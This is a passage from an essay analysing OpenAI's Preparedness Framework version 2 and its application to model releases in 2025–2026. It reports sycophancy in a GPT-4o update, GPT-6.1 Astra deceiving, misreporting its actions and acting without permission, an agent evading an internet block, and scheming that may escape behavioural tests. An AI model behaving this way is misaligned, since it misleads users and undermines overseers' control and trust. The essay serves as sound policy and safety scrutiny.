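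| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | o3 with more computing power per answer | None of its own | o3's | o3's |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | New agent | System card | High in biology, as a precaution | New |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | New flagship | System card | High in biology, as a precaution | New |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Update to GPT-5 | Addendum | High in biology | OpenAI cited GPT-5's |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Programming model | System card | High in biology | New |
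| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update to the GPT-5 family | Update to GPT-5's card | High in biology | New |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming model | System card | High in biology; High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | New |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | New flagship | System card | High in biology and cybersecurity | New |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | New flagship and two cheaper models | System card | High in biology and cybersecurity | New |
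| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New flagship | System card | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | New |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Two cheaper models | Appendix to Astra's card | High in biology and cybersecurity | New, but fewer for Luna |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots | Always-on agents powered by Astra | Appendix to Astra's card | Astra's | Astra's, plus new tests of safeguards |
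| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Upgrade to GPT-6 Sol | Launch page with a safety section | Unconfirmed | New tests of behaviour; capability tests unconfirmed |

GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3. Over the next 336 days, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, an average of one every 67 days. Astra followed 56 days after GPT-5.6. The cheaper models changed even faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, then published updates covering it on 7 and 29 October. In late November, four of the eight newest documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page were updates or addenda to earlier cards.

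These gaps limit how much OpenAI can learn from one model's public use before releasing the next. We can't infer from them how long testing took, because OpenAI can test several models at once.

o3-pro is the simplest case of an inherited rating. OpenAI referred users to o3's card because both products used the same underlying model. That is reasonable only if OpenAI's original tests gave o3 about as much effort per question as o3-pro uses. The same problem came up with GPT-5.4 Pro, which the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover. Version 2 calls for tests at the highest-capability settings because products with identical weights can differ in capability.

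### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it adopted version 2, so the 2023 version applied to that launch. Version 2 was in force when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, but OpenAI still issued no system card.

Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at the time, defended this by saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3. This is a decent argument under version 2, because the SAG had found o3 below High in every Tracked Category, and a model weaker in all the relevant skills would be below High too.

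The argument depends on GPT-4.1 being weaker in the relevant skills, but general intelligence is only a rough guide to those. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing a few scores on the dangerous-capability tests. Instead, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it launched a web page with results on more ordinary safety questions, such as how often its models produced forbidden content. Developers who used GPT-4.1 on its first day could not check the comparison with o3, because OpenAI did not publish o3's system card until two days later.

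OpenAI later covered part of this model line in a full system card. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI lists the smallest version of its new thinking model as the successor to GPT-4.1-nano and says that an appendix contains evaluations of models other than the two main ones.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

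On 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked useful alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more likely to agree with users.

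OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

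Better compliance with version 2 would not have prevented this, because sycophancy is not a Tracked Category. An update can make a model more sycophantic without making it any better at biology or hacking, so OpenAI could have run every scalable evaluation in the framework without detecting the problem.

The case still matters for the framework because OpenAI made a small change, saw good scores and discounted the experts who had noticed a problem. It could make the same mistake with a dangerous skill that its automated tests don't measure. An expert who thinks a model has become surprisingly good at laboratory advice should be able to delay a release without first creating a benchmark to show it.

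OpenAI promised several changes to its review of updates. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release even when its metrics looked good. It would add an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce subtle updates as well as large ones. The changes are sensible, but OpenAI made them outside version 2, so they did not alter the framework's rules on which updates need a Capabilities Report.

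### High as a precaution

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and complete tasks on a virtual computer. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5 three weeks later.

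In December 2025, a short Bloomberg notice reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High cybersecurity risk (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI designated High in cybersecurity, again because the company could not rule the capability out.

OpenAI is right to treat a model as High when a test is inconclusive. If the model turns out not to be High, OpenAI has spent money on monitoring and annoyed some legitimate researchers, whereas wrongly treating a model as safe could help someone start an epidemic. The policy also makes frequent updates easier to manage, because OpenAI can keep the safeguards in place without proving each time that the new model needs them.

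The designation is less useful as information about a model's capability. "High" can mean that a model has clearly crossed the threshold or that OpenAI could not show it hadn't. Every flagship model in the table since GPT-5 has carried the High designation for biology, so the label alone would not reveal a large increase in capability between two of them. A reader of the GPT-5.1 addendum, for example, could see that the High rating still stood, but not how much closer the update had come to Critical.

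### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The group said OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards that version 2 requires when staff use a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale. It argued that this also violated SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

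OpenAI denied this. As Fortune reported, the company said it was confident that it had complied with the law and that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. OpenAI read the misalignment requirement as applying only to models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. Its indirect tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts, including the SAG, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

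The Midas Project seems to have the better reading. The cybersecurity requirement in version 2 mentions large-scale internal use but not autonomy. The condition OpenAI relied on comes from the separate passage on long-range autonomy. One could still argue that the two passages should be read together, since a model that can't pursue a plan for long is less likely to do serious damage on its own. That would be a good reason to amend the rule, but a weaker one for reading an extra condition into it after a release.

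Whether OpenAI broke the rule also depends on how widely its staff used the model. OpenAI had said that its Codex team used early versions to debug the model's own training, but outsiders could not tell whether internal use was large-scale.

OpenAI still seems to interpret the requirement similarly. It says in Astra's card that the framework requires safeguards for internal use because of the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". The disagreement makes little difference for Astra, which has both. It would matter for a cheaper model that OpenAI considers High in cybersecurity but not autonomous enough.

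The SAG's agreement also can't settle a dispute like this for outsiders. The group is well placed to judge whether a model can work autonomously, but it is not an independent judge of a critic's claim that OpenAI has misread its own policy, because it oversees that policy.

### What GPT-6 Sol and Luna inherited

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 more gradually than usual. On 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, it first gave a small group of trusted partners a preview of the three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and said it would keep testing. It released them more broadly on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three the same ratings as in the preview, with safeguards adapted to each model.

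Ten weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same ratings and safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. It ran new capability tests on both models, tested their refusals again and wrote a new internal Safeguards Report. The SAG concluded that it had enough evidence to recommend placing both models below Critical in cybersecurity. Renewing much of the evidence for existing safeguards before reusing them is a good way to handle an update.

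The new evidence was mixed. GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in difficult cyber conversations based on real chats, its average safety score fell from 0.983 to 0.957, and Luna's fell from 0.986 to 0.951. If those scores are shares of safe responses, unsafe ones became about two and a half times as common for Sol and three and a half times as common for Luna. OpenAI calls these regressions modest and points out that refusals are only one layer of protection. Someone relying on the old refusal results would have missed both changes.

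OpenAI took one shortcut by skipping the Critical biology tests for Luna. Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests, and Sol was below the Critical thresholds, so OpenAI inferred that Luna would be too.

That is probably true, but the inference is not certain. The High tests mostly concern laboratory troubleshooting, while the Critical tests involve predictions from unpublished biological data, so a model may rank differently on the two sets. On a Critical test about how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together, GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to the threshold than either GPT-6 Sol or Astra. The scores were all well short of the thresholds, so the risk of being wrong about Luna seems small. For a model nearer to Critical, running the tests would be much better than inferring the results.

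OpenAI reused more of its earlier assessments for dots. Because dots use Astra, it gave them Astra's ratings in biology and cybersecurity without reporting new capability tests. It concentrated on what had changed, namely that a dot has its own cloud computer, reads incoming messages and may work for a long time unattended. In one test, OpenAI sent dots a total of 50,000 simulated emails, a third of them attacks, and saw no attack succeed. Astra's cyber safeguards blocked similar shares of dangerous work in dots and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The company wrote a new Safeguards Report, and the SAG again made a recommendation.

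In cybersecurity, inheriting the rating is safe because Astra is already at Critical, the highest level. Inheriting it is harder to justify in biology, where Astra is at High. One way to reach Critical is to produce a dangerous biological agent without human help, and a system that works persistently with many connected tools might get further with that than the same model in a shorter session. OpenAI reports no rating for dots in AI self-improvement, where Astra was below High, although always-on agents could plausibly matter there too.

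### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

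Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI wanted models to stay within their authorised scope without giving up when a task became difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but did not meet OpenAI's standards for staying within scope or honest reporting. Persistence and staying within scope can conflict in training, because a model rewarded for getting past obstacles may learn to treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

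This decision was separate from OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a block on internet access. Mint reports that OpenAI said the incident involved a different model.

Like the GPT-4o update, GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour, for which version 2 has no capability threshold, but this time OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. That is some evidence that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to let problems such as deception block a launch, although much else had changed by then, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Version 2 may also have influenced the decision, because it requires a model at Critical in cybersecurity to have safeguards against its own harmful actions. A tendency to exceed its authority would weaken the case that those safeguards were sufficient. In the reported statements, OpenAI attributed the decision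 to its safety and alignment standards and did not mention a finding by the SAG.

OpenAI has not said how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of its standard. The standard must have allowed some disobedience, because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, tried to get round an explicit warning in 17.4% of runs in one test at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI says this test mainly involves low-stakes situations and leaves out protections that would plausibly stop many of the attempts. Without the equivalent figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was slightly or much worse.

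*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The outcome doesn't answer that objection, because OpenAI had the evidence, set the standard, and could have released the model without outsiders knowing how it had performed.

The day after OpenAI confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, it released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol with "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that it was more transparent and better at following safety restrictions, and made no attempt to bypass an automated safety review. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in similar areas, so it makes sense that OpenAI treated the two models differently despite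 their shared version number.

GPT-6 Sol, which had been found to be below Critical in cybersecurity, was on the market for seven days before OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) puts the new model four points above GPT-6 Sol on its general index and one point below GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical. On that index, the update closed four fifths of the gap between a High model and a Critical one.

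General ability and hacking ability can differ a great deal, so that doesn't mean GPT-6.1 Sol was four fifths of the way to Critical. GPT-6 Sol was only five points behind Astra on the index, but it succeeded 5.5% of the time in OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol might likewise have caught up with Astra in office work and remained far behind in building exploits. But it also gained 12 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, which is closer to the skills an attacker needs than office work is.

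Gains this large are a good reason to run the full set of cyber tests on GPT-6.1 Sol instead of carrying over GPT-6 Sol's rating. They arguably give the update a "plausible chance" of reaching Critical, which is the framework's criterion for coverage. The model's low cost is another reason. Artificial Analysis found that a task on its index cost an average of $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 with Astra, so an attacker could make four or five attempts for the price of one with Astra.

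### What outsiders cannot see

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was publishing more about ordinary updates than it had in the spring of 2025. When it updated the models in ChatGPT on 6 August, it issued a separate system card for the August versions, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026). This was useful because two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were then in public use, and a customer who knew only the product name could easily have looked up the wrong safety results. People chatting in ChatGPT had the August version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work still had July's. The card distinguishes them by month of release.

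Older system cards are vaguer about versions. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that its figures for existing models such as o1 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. A changed score could reflect a change in the model or chance variation between tests, and readers can't tell which. They also can't tell whether anyone checked the later version against the framework.

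OpenAI dates the o3 and o4-mini system card 16 April 2025 on its main website, but the copy on its deployment safety site is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the framework it cites existed. The earlier date is presumably a clerical error, though it would still mislead anyone trying to work out which version of the framework applied.

The more serious gap concerns the SAG's advice. In its public summaries of the Safeguards Reports for GPT-6 Sol, Luna and dots, OpenAI says that Leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but doesn't say what the SAG recommended or whether it attached any conditions.

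Outsiders can count the addenda, but they can't work out what share of updates OpenAI tested without a list of the undocumented ones. If the GPT-4o update had made the model slightly better at planning an attack instead of obviously sycophantic, users would have had little reason to complain, and OpenAI might have left it in place.

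## What did the revision loosen, and what did it tighten?

In version 2, OpenAI weakened or dropped most of its 2023 promises about how often it would test its models and who would check the results. For frequent updates, the most important of these changes is the loss of the old rule on when to test. OpenAI also corrected a serious flaw in how it judged safeguards and began to address the danger of misaligned models inside the company.

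| Subject | 2023 version | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | As often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change, including at every increase of more than 2x in effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough | Before each covered deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it | Looser |
| Fine-tuned versions | Test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Mentions fine-tuning only for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Looser |
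| Record of risk | A frequently updated scorecard, with levels before and after safeguards | A Capabilities Report for each covered deployment | Looser |
| Routine reports | Monthly, to the SAG, Leadership and the board, though any of them could change the schedule | None | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of evaluations and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testers are available | Looser |
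| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | "Deprioritized" | Looser |
| Limit on release | Risk after safeguards no higher than "medium" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed |
| Tests of safeguards | Rerun the capability tests with safeguards in place | Test each safeguard directly and record the results in a Safeguards Report | Tighter |
| Misalignment in internal use | One sentence, about models at critical risk | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models at High in cybersecurity | Mostly tighter |
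| New deployment conditions | No specific rule | Covered if an existing report no longer reasonably applies | Tighter |

The change log that OpenAI attached to version 2 omits much of the loosening. One of its 12 entries mentions the drills, but none mentions that version 2 dropped the compute trigger, the monthly reports, the audits and the general requirement to test fine-tuned versions.

### When OpenAI has to test

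In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations "continually", before, during and after training. One trigger for new tests was an increase of more than 2x in effective compute, a term it did not define. Researchers generally use it for the computing power spent on training, adjusted for how efficiently the training method uses that power:

effective compute = computing power × efficiency of the method

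Suppose one model took 100 units of computing power to train and its successor takes 150. If the new training method is 1.4 times as efficient, effective compute rises to 150 × 1.4 = 210 units and the trigger applies, even though raw computing power rose by only 50%.

This was a sensible trigger for testing at a company that improved its models mainly through larger training runs. It could also stop small steps from adding up unnoticed, provided that OpenAI measured each increase from the last test. In its summary of the policy, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", which suggests successive doublings. A model that ended with ten times the effective compute of the last one tested would have passed three doublings during training.

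The doubling trigger fits reasoning models poorly. Suppose a round of post-training uses 5% as much computing power as the original training. If OpenAI counted only raw computing power, it could release about 20 such updates before the total doubled. To count efficiency as well, it would have to estimate how much computing power the old method would have needed for the same result, so it would have to test the model before knowing whether the trigger required a test. The estimate might also vary by subject, such as three times as much for programming and 1.2 times as much for biology.

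Version 1's broader promise to catch any non-trivial capability change mattered more for updates, because it applied regardless of what caused the gain. A five-point rise on a dangerous-capability test is arguably non-trivial, but under version 2 an incremental update with that gain could fall outside the framework.

OpenAI's reasons for the revision make this change hard to justify. Its announcement presented scalable evaluations as a way "to support more frequent testing". Automation makes it much easier to test after every non-trivial change, yet OpenAI withdrew its promise to do so just as it adopted automated tests. The old rule also called for specially fine-tuned models, which may have made it impractical, but OpenAI could have kept the rule for automated tests and saved the fine-tuning for larger changes.

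It is unclear whether OpenAI ever applied the 2x trigger. To show that it had, the company would need to publish the effective compute at which it ran each test. Documents such as OpenAI's *o1 system card* report Preparedness evaluations of particular models, but a finished model's score doesn't show that OpenAI also tested at each earlier doubling. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman accuses OpenAI of ignoring several 2023 promises but does not discuss this one. The trigger may have had little effect, but it gave outsiders a specific question to ask.

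Version 2 better covers changes in deployment conditions, such as releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. These changes leave effective compute the same, so the old trigger would not have applied.

### Fine-tuned versions

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised version 2 for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. He wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025). He also said he was happy overall to see an update, which he thought had taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

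Adler is right about the text. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions "designed for the particular misuse vector", which meant, for example, training a model on biology before testing its biological capabilities. The only example in version 2 of when to fine-tune is a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. "Quietly" is also fair, since the change log describes this part of the revision as providing "more detail".

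A reasonable argument for the new rule is that testing a specially trained version of a model can overstate the risk of the release. If OpenAI hosts the model and nobody else can fine-tune it, that version may be more dangerous than anything an attacker could obtain.

But OpenAI itself will probably train the model further. Testing a fine-tuned version gives some idea of what later updates could achieve, which a company needs to know if it wants to skip some tests. OpenAI relied on this reasoning when it released the gpt-oss-safeguard models without repeating its worst-case tests. Training in general reasoning may add skills that narrow fine-tuning does not, but a test of a fine-tuned version is still stronger evidence than a score from the released version alone.

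Adler made a more general case in his post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist when the model is released, because people later fine-tune it and build better scaffolds. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. His reply is persuasive as far as it goes, because being unable to test every future version doesn't justify leaving out a stronger one that already exists.

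According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI ignored the fine-tuning requirement while it was in force. If so, version 2 brought the text closer to the company's practice and may not have changed the tests.

Stein-Perlman also puts less weight than most critics on testing before release. He says OpenAI has rushed evaluations to avoid delaying a launch, and the Financial Times reported something similar in April 2025. If a company won't delay, he would prefer that it keep a safety buffer below each threshold and do some of the testing later. That could suit frequent updates if the buffer is large enough. Tests on fine-tuned versions would help OpenAI decide its size.

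### Reports, audits and drills

Under the 2023 version, a Preparedness team maintained a scorecard of OpenAI's risks and sent a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board. The report was supposed to include forecasts and evidence of misuse as well as test results. The SAG chair, Leadership or the board could change the schedule, so OpenAI could have made the reports much less frequent without breaking its own policy.

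In version 2, the SAG receives reports on individual covered deployments. At OpenAI's pace in late 2026, these could arrive more than once a month, but they don't have to mention updates that staff judged out of scope. A regular report on the company's overall risk would have been a natural place to notice that several small updates had added up to a large one.

The revision also weakened the board's position. In 2023, OpenAI promised to send the board appropriate documentation without waiting for a request and to consult it when appointing the SAG. Version 2 omits both promises. It also doesn't name the Preparedness team or give it any duties. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded that team in July 2026, which the company denied. Disbanding it would have conflicted with the 2023 version but probably not with version 2.

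One of the strongest promises in the old text was that qualified outsiders would audit OpenAI's evaluations, by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods, and would check the corresponding safeguards. The SAG would decide how often these audits happened. In version 2, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

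Outsiders have nevertheless run their own tests on many of OpenAI's models since then, including o3 and Astra. This is useful, but it differs from an audit, which checks whether OpenAI's tests measure what the company says they do. An auditor might notice, for example, that a label in the test software gives away part of the answer, as happened in one of OpenAI's biology tests.

Stein-Perlman calls the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest" because he thinks OpenAI ignored the old audit commitment. The added honesty has some value, since a false promise can make people feel safer than they should, but OpenAI could also have achieved it by commissioning the audits.

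The yearly drills were meant to prepare OpenAI's staff to respond to fast-moving emergencies, including under commercial pressure. OpenAI says in version 2 that it has shifted its attention to continuous red-teaming of its safeguards. Red-teaming can show that a monitor misses an attack, but not whether the person who receives its warning will know what to do. We can't know whether a drill would have changed the responders' advice before the Hugging Face attack, but drills are meant for practising that kind of decision.

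### Safeguards without a pass mark

Under the old framework, OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying risk if safeguards brought its score down to medium, because the limit applied to risk after safeguards. OpenAI gave restricting access to trusted users as a possible way to lower the score. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one, which makes the change sound larger than it was.

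The old limit was also easier to meet than it looked, because OpenAI planned to measure the remaining risk by rerunning the capability tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls this method flawed, and Stein-Perlman calls it "totally inadequate". Suppose a model answers 80% of a test correctly without safeguards, but refuses 99% of the questions with them. Its score falls to about 1%, although an attacker with a reliable jailbreak can still get correct answers to 80% of the questions. OpenAI said it would try to test the worst known case, which might have included jailbreaks, but it did not require this.

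Testing each safeguard directly is an improvement, particularly for updates, because OpenAI can see which protection has weakened instead of looking only at a combined score.

OpenAI said in its announcement that the revision had "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. That claim is hard to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's objection that version 2 states no level of assurance. He points out that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so readers learn almost nothing from the phrase about any particular capability.

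His argument is stronger. A single minimum result might not suit every safeguard, and a fixed one could become outdated as attackers improve, but OpenAI could still set a separate minimum for each kind of test. It already suggests measuring how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources, so it could specify how many hours of expert work a model at High must withstand.

### Misaligned models inside the company

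The 2023 version had one sentence on alignment, in which OpenAI said that protecting against critical risk required "dependable evidence" that a model would not begin critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment when staff use a model with High capability in cybersecurity on a large scale, and it describes several ways to argue that the risk is under control.

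Stein-Perlman thinks this is much better than the old text, but he worries about some of the arguments OpenAI would accept. One is that the model has good values, which OpenAI might support with red-teaming and a lack of problems in earlier deployments. He argues that behavioural tests can't be strong evidence against scheming, because a model might act harmfully so rarely that it never does during testing.

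The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model would sabotage one task in a million. In 10,000 test tasks, the chance of seeing it happen even once is about 1%:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

If staff then gave the model 10 million tasks, OpenAI should expect about ten acts of sabotage. This estimate doesn't assume that the model can recognise the tests, and the problem would be worse if it could.

OpenAI accepts a single type of argument as enough for each route to harm, so in principle it could rely on evidence of good values without adding effective monitoring. Stein-Perlman is more hopeful about arguments based on oversight and on restricting what a model can do, which can work even if the model's values are bad. But he expects OpenAI's assessments of these arguments to have serious flaws unless OpenAI provides more detail.

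By November 2026, OpenAI was doing more than version 2 required. In its account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools and relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. These measures address part of the problem, but they followed the break-in at Hugging Face and did not come from the framework's wording.

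The old sentence was more demanding in one way. If OpenAI had dependable evidence that a model would never begin a catastrophic task on its own, the model would be mostly safe. Stein-Perlman makes this point, but adds that OpenAI clearly wasn't taking the sentence seriously and didn't indicate how it would get the evidence.

### Which thresholds moved

If OpenAI raises a threshold, fewer updates could plausibly reach it, so the framework covers fewer of them. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum response to the 2023 version, expressed hope that OpenAI would lower its thresholds in the finished text. OpenAI lowered some and raised others.

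The revision made the Critical threshold in cybersecurity easier to reach. One route in the 2023 version required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which version 2 reduced to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's success against two hardened targets would have fallen far short of the 2023 requirement. Astra might still have qualified under that version by planning and carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal, a route that is the same in both versions.

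In biology, OpenAI raised the Critical threshold. Under the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it would enable anyone to create a known biological threat. Under the 2025 version, such a model could remain at High, so OpenAI would not need safeguards against misuse until public release.

AI self-improvement changed even more. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by conducting AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. Under version 2, a model reaches Critical only if it is a superhuman research agent or speeds up progress fivefold for several months. The ability to survive and replicate outside OpenAI's control used to be another route to Critical, but OpenAI moved it into the Research Categories, which have no threshold that can bring an update into scope.

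Some current definitions are also vague. Stein-Perlman notes that the High biology threshold could mean a model that helps 0.01% of novices or one that helps all of them. He also worries that the High cybersecurity threshold requires automation, because a model could make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them.

OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, the levels below High, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. The company explained that these levels had played no operational part in its work. They were still useful to readers, because a move from low to medium was an early sign that a line of models was becoming more dangerous. Models can now become considerably more capable over a series of updates while their public rating stays "below High".

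### Persuasion

The 2023 version tracked a model's ability to persuade people. A model counted as medium if its arguments were as persuasive as typical human writing, and as high if it matched someone who could change opinion across a country. According to Axios, OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium when the company dropped the category.

In version 2, OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It would deal with them through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought this reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with weapons or cyberattacks. Stein-Perlman also agreed with removing persuasion, though he was still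 somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

Others objected. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored the particular danger to children and to people under authoritarian governments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first framework, and its absence a gap in other companies' frameworks.

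Mowshowitz's complaint is the strongest of these. OpenAI can reasonably say that the harms of persuasion are too gradual to meet its criteria for a Tracked Category. But the Research Categories are for capabilities that fail those criteria and could still contribute to severe harm. Large-scale political manipulation seems to belong there.

Removing persuasion also affected more than political arguments, because in 2023 OpenAI had placed its tests of deception and social engineering under that category. Version 2 mentions both within Research Categories, which OpenAI does not have to test at every covered deployment. This matters for updates because post-training often changes how a model talks to people, and could make it more manipulative.

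The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released ten days after adopting version 2. The category's tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, but the updated GPT-4o mostly encouraged beliefs that users already held.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies gave less priority to risks just as their systems approached them. The timing fits her concern, since persuasion was rated medium, one level below the rating that would have restricted a release. But OpenAI kept the biology category, which was also at medium for o1, so the timing doesn't prove that it dropped persuasion for this reason.

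### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support the claim that they are.

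Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signalling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone". Stein-Perlman, however, called the section good. He does not trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rival, but thinks a promise to admit the change is better than no promise. He also thinks it might make it easier for the company to acknowledge weak safeguards.

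The basic idea is sound, because if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI may inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm. The conditions also limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, which must remain stronger than the other developer's. But that developer could be the least careful in the industry, in which case slightly stronger safeguards would offer little protection.

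Small increases in risk can accumulate here too. Suppose ten companies each relax their safeguards and each raises the total risk by 3%, which none of them considers meaningful. Together they raise it by about 34%:

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

A limit on the cumulative increase since the first adjustment would reduce this danger.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's standards less visibly. The SAG takes other companies' models into account in its ordinary review of safeguards, and OpenAI isn't required to acknowledge this publicly. It could therefore approve an update on the basis of rivals' models without announcing that it had adjusted anything.

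### What can a voluntary policy guarantee?

The most sweeping criticism is by Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for the people who use it. A speed bump discourages fast driving, for example, while a locked gate refuses entry. They ask what the text of version 2 requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe effects that nobody can work around.

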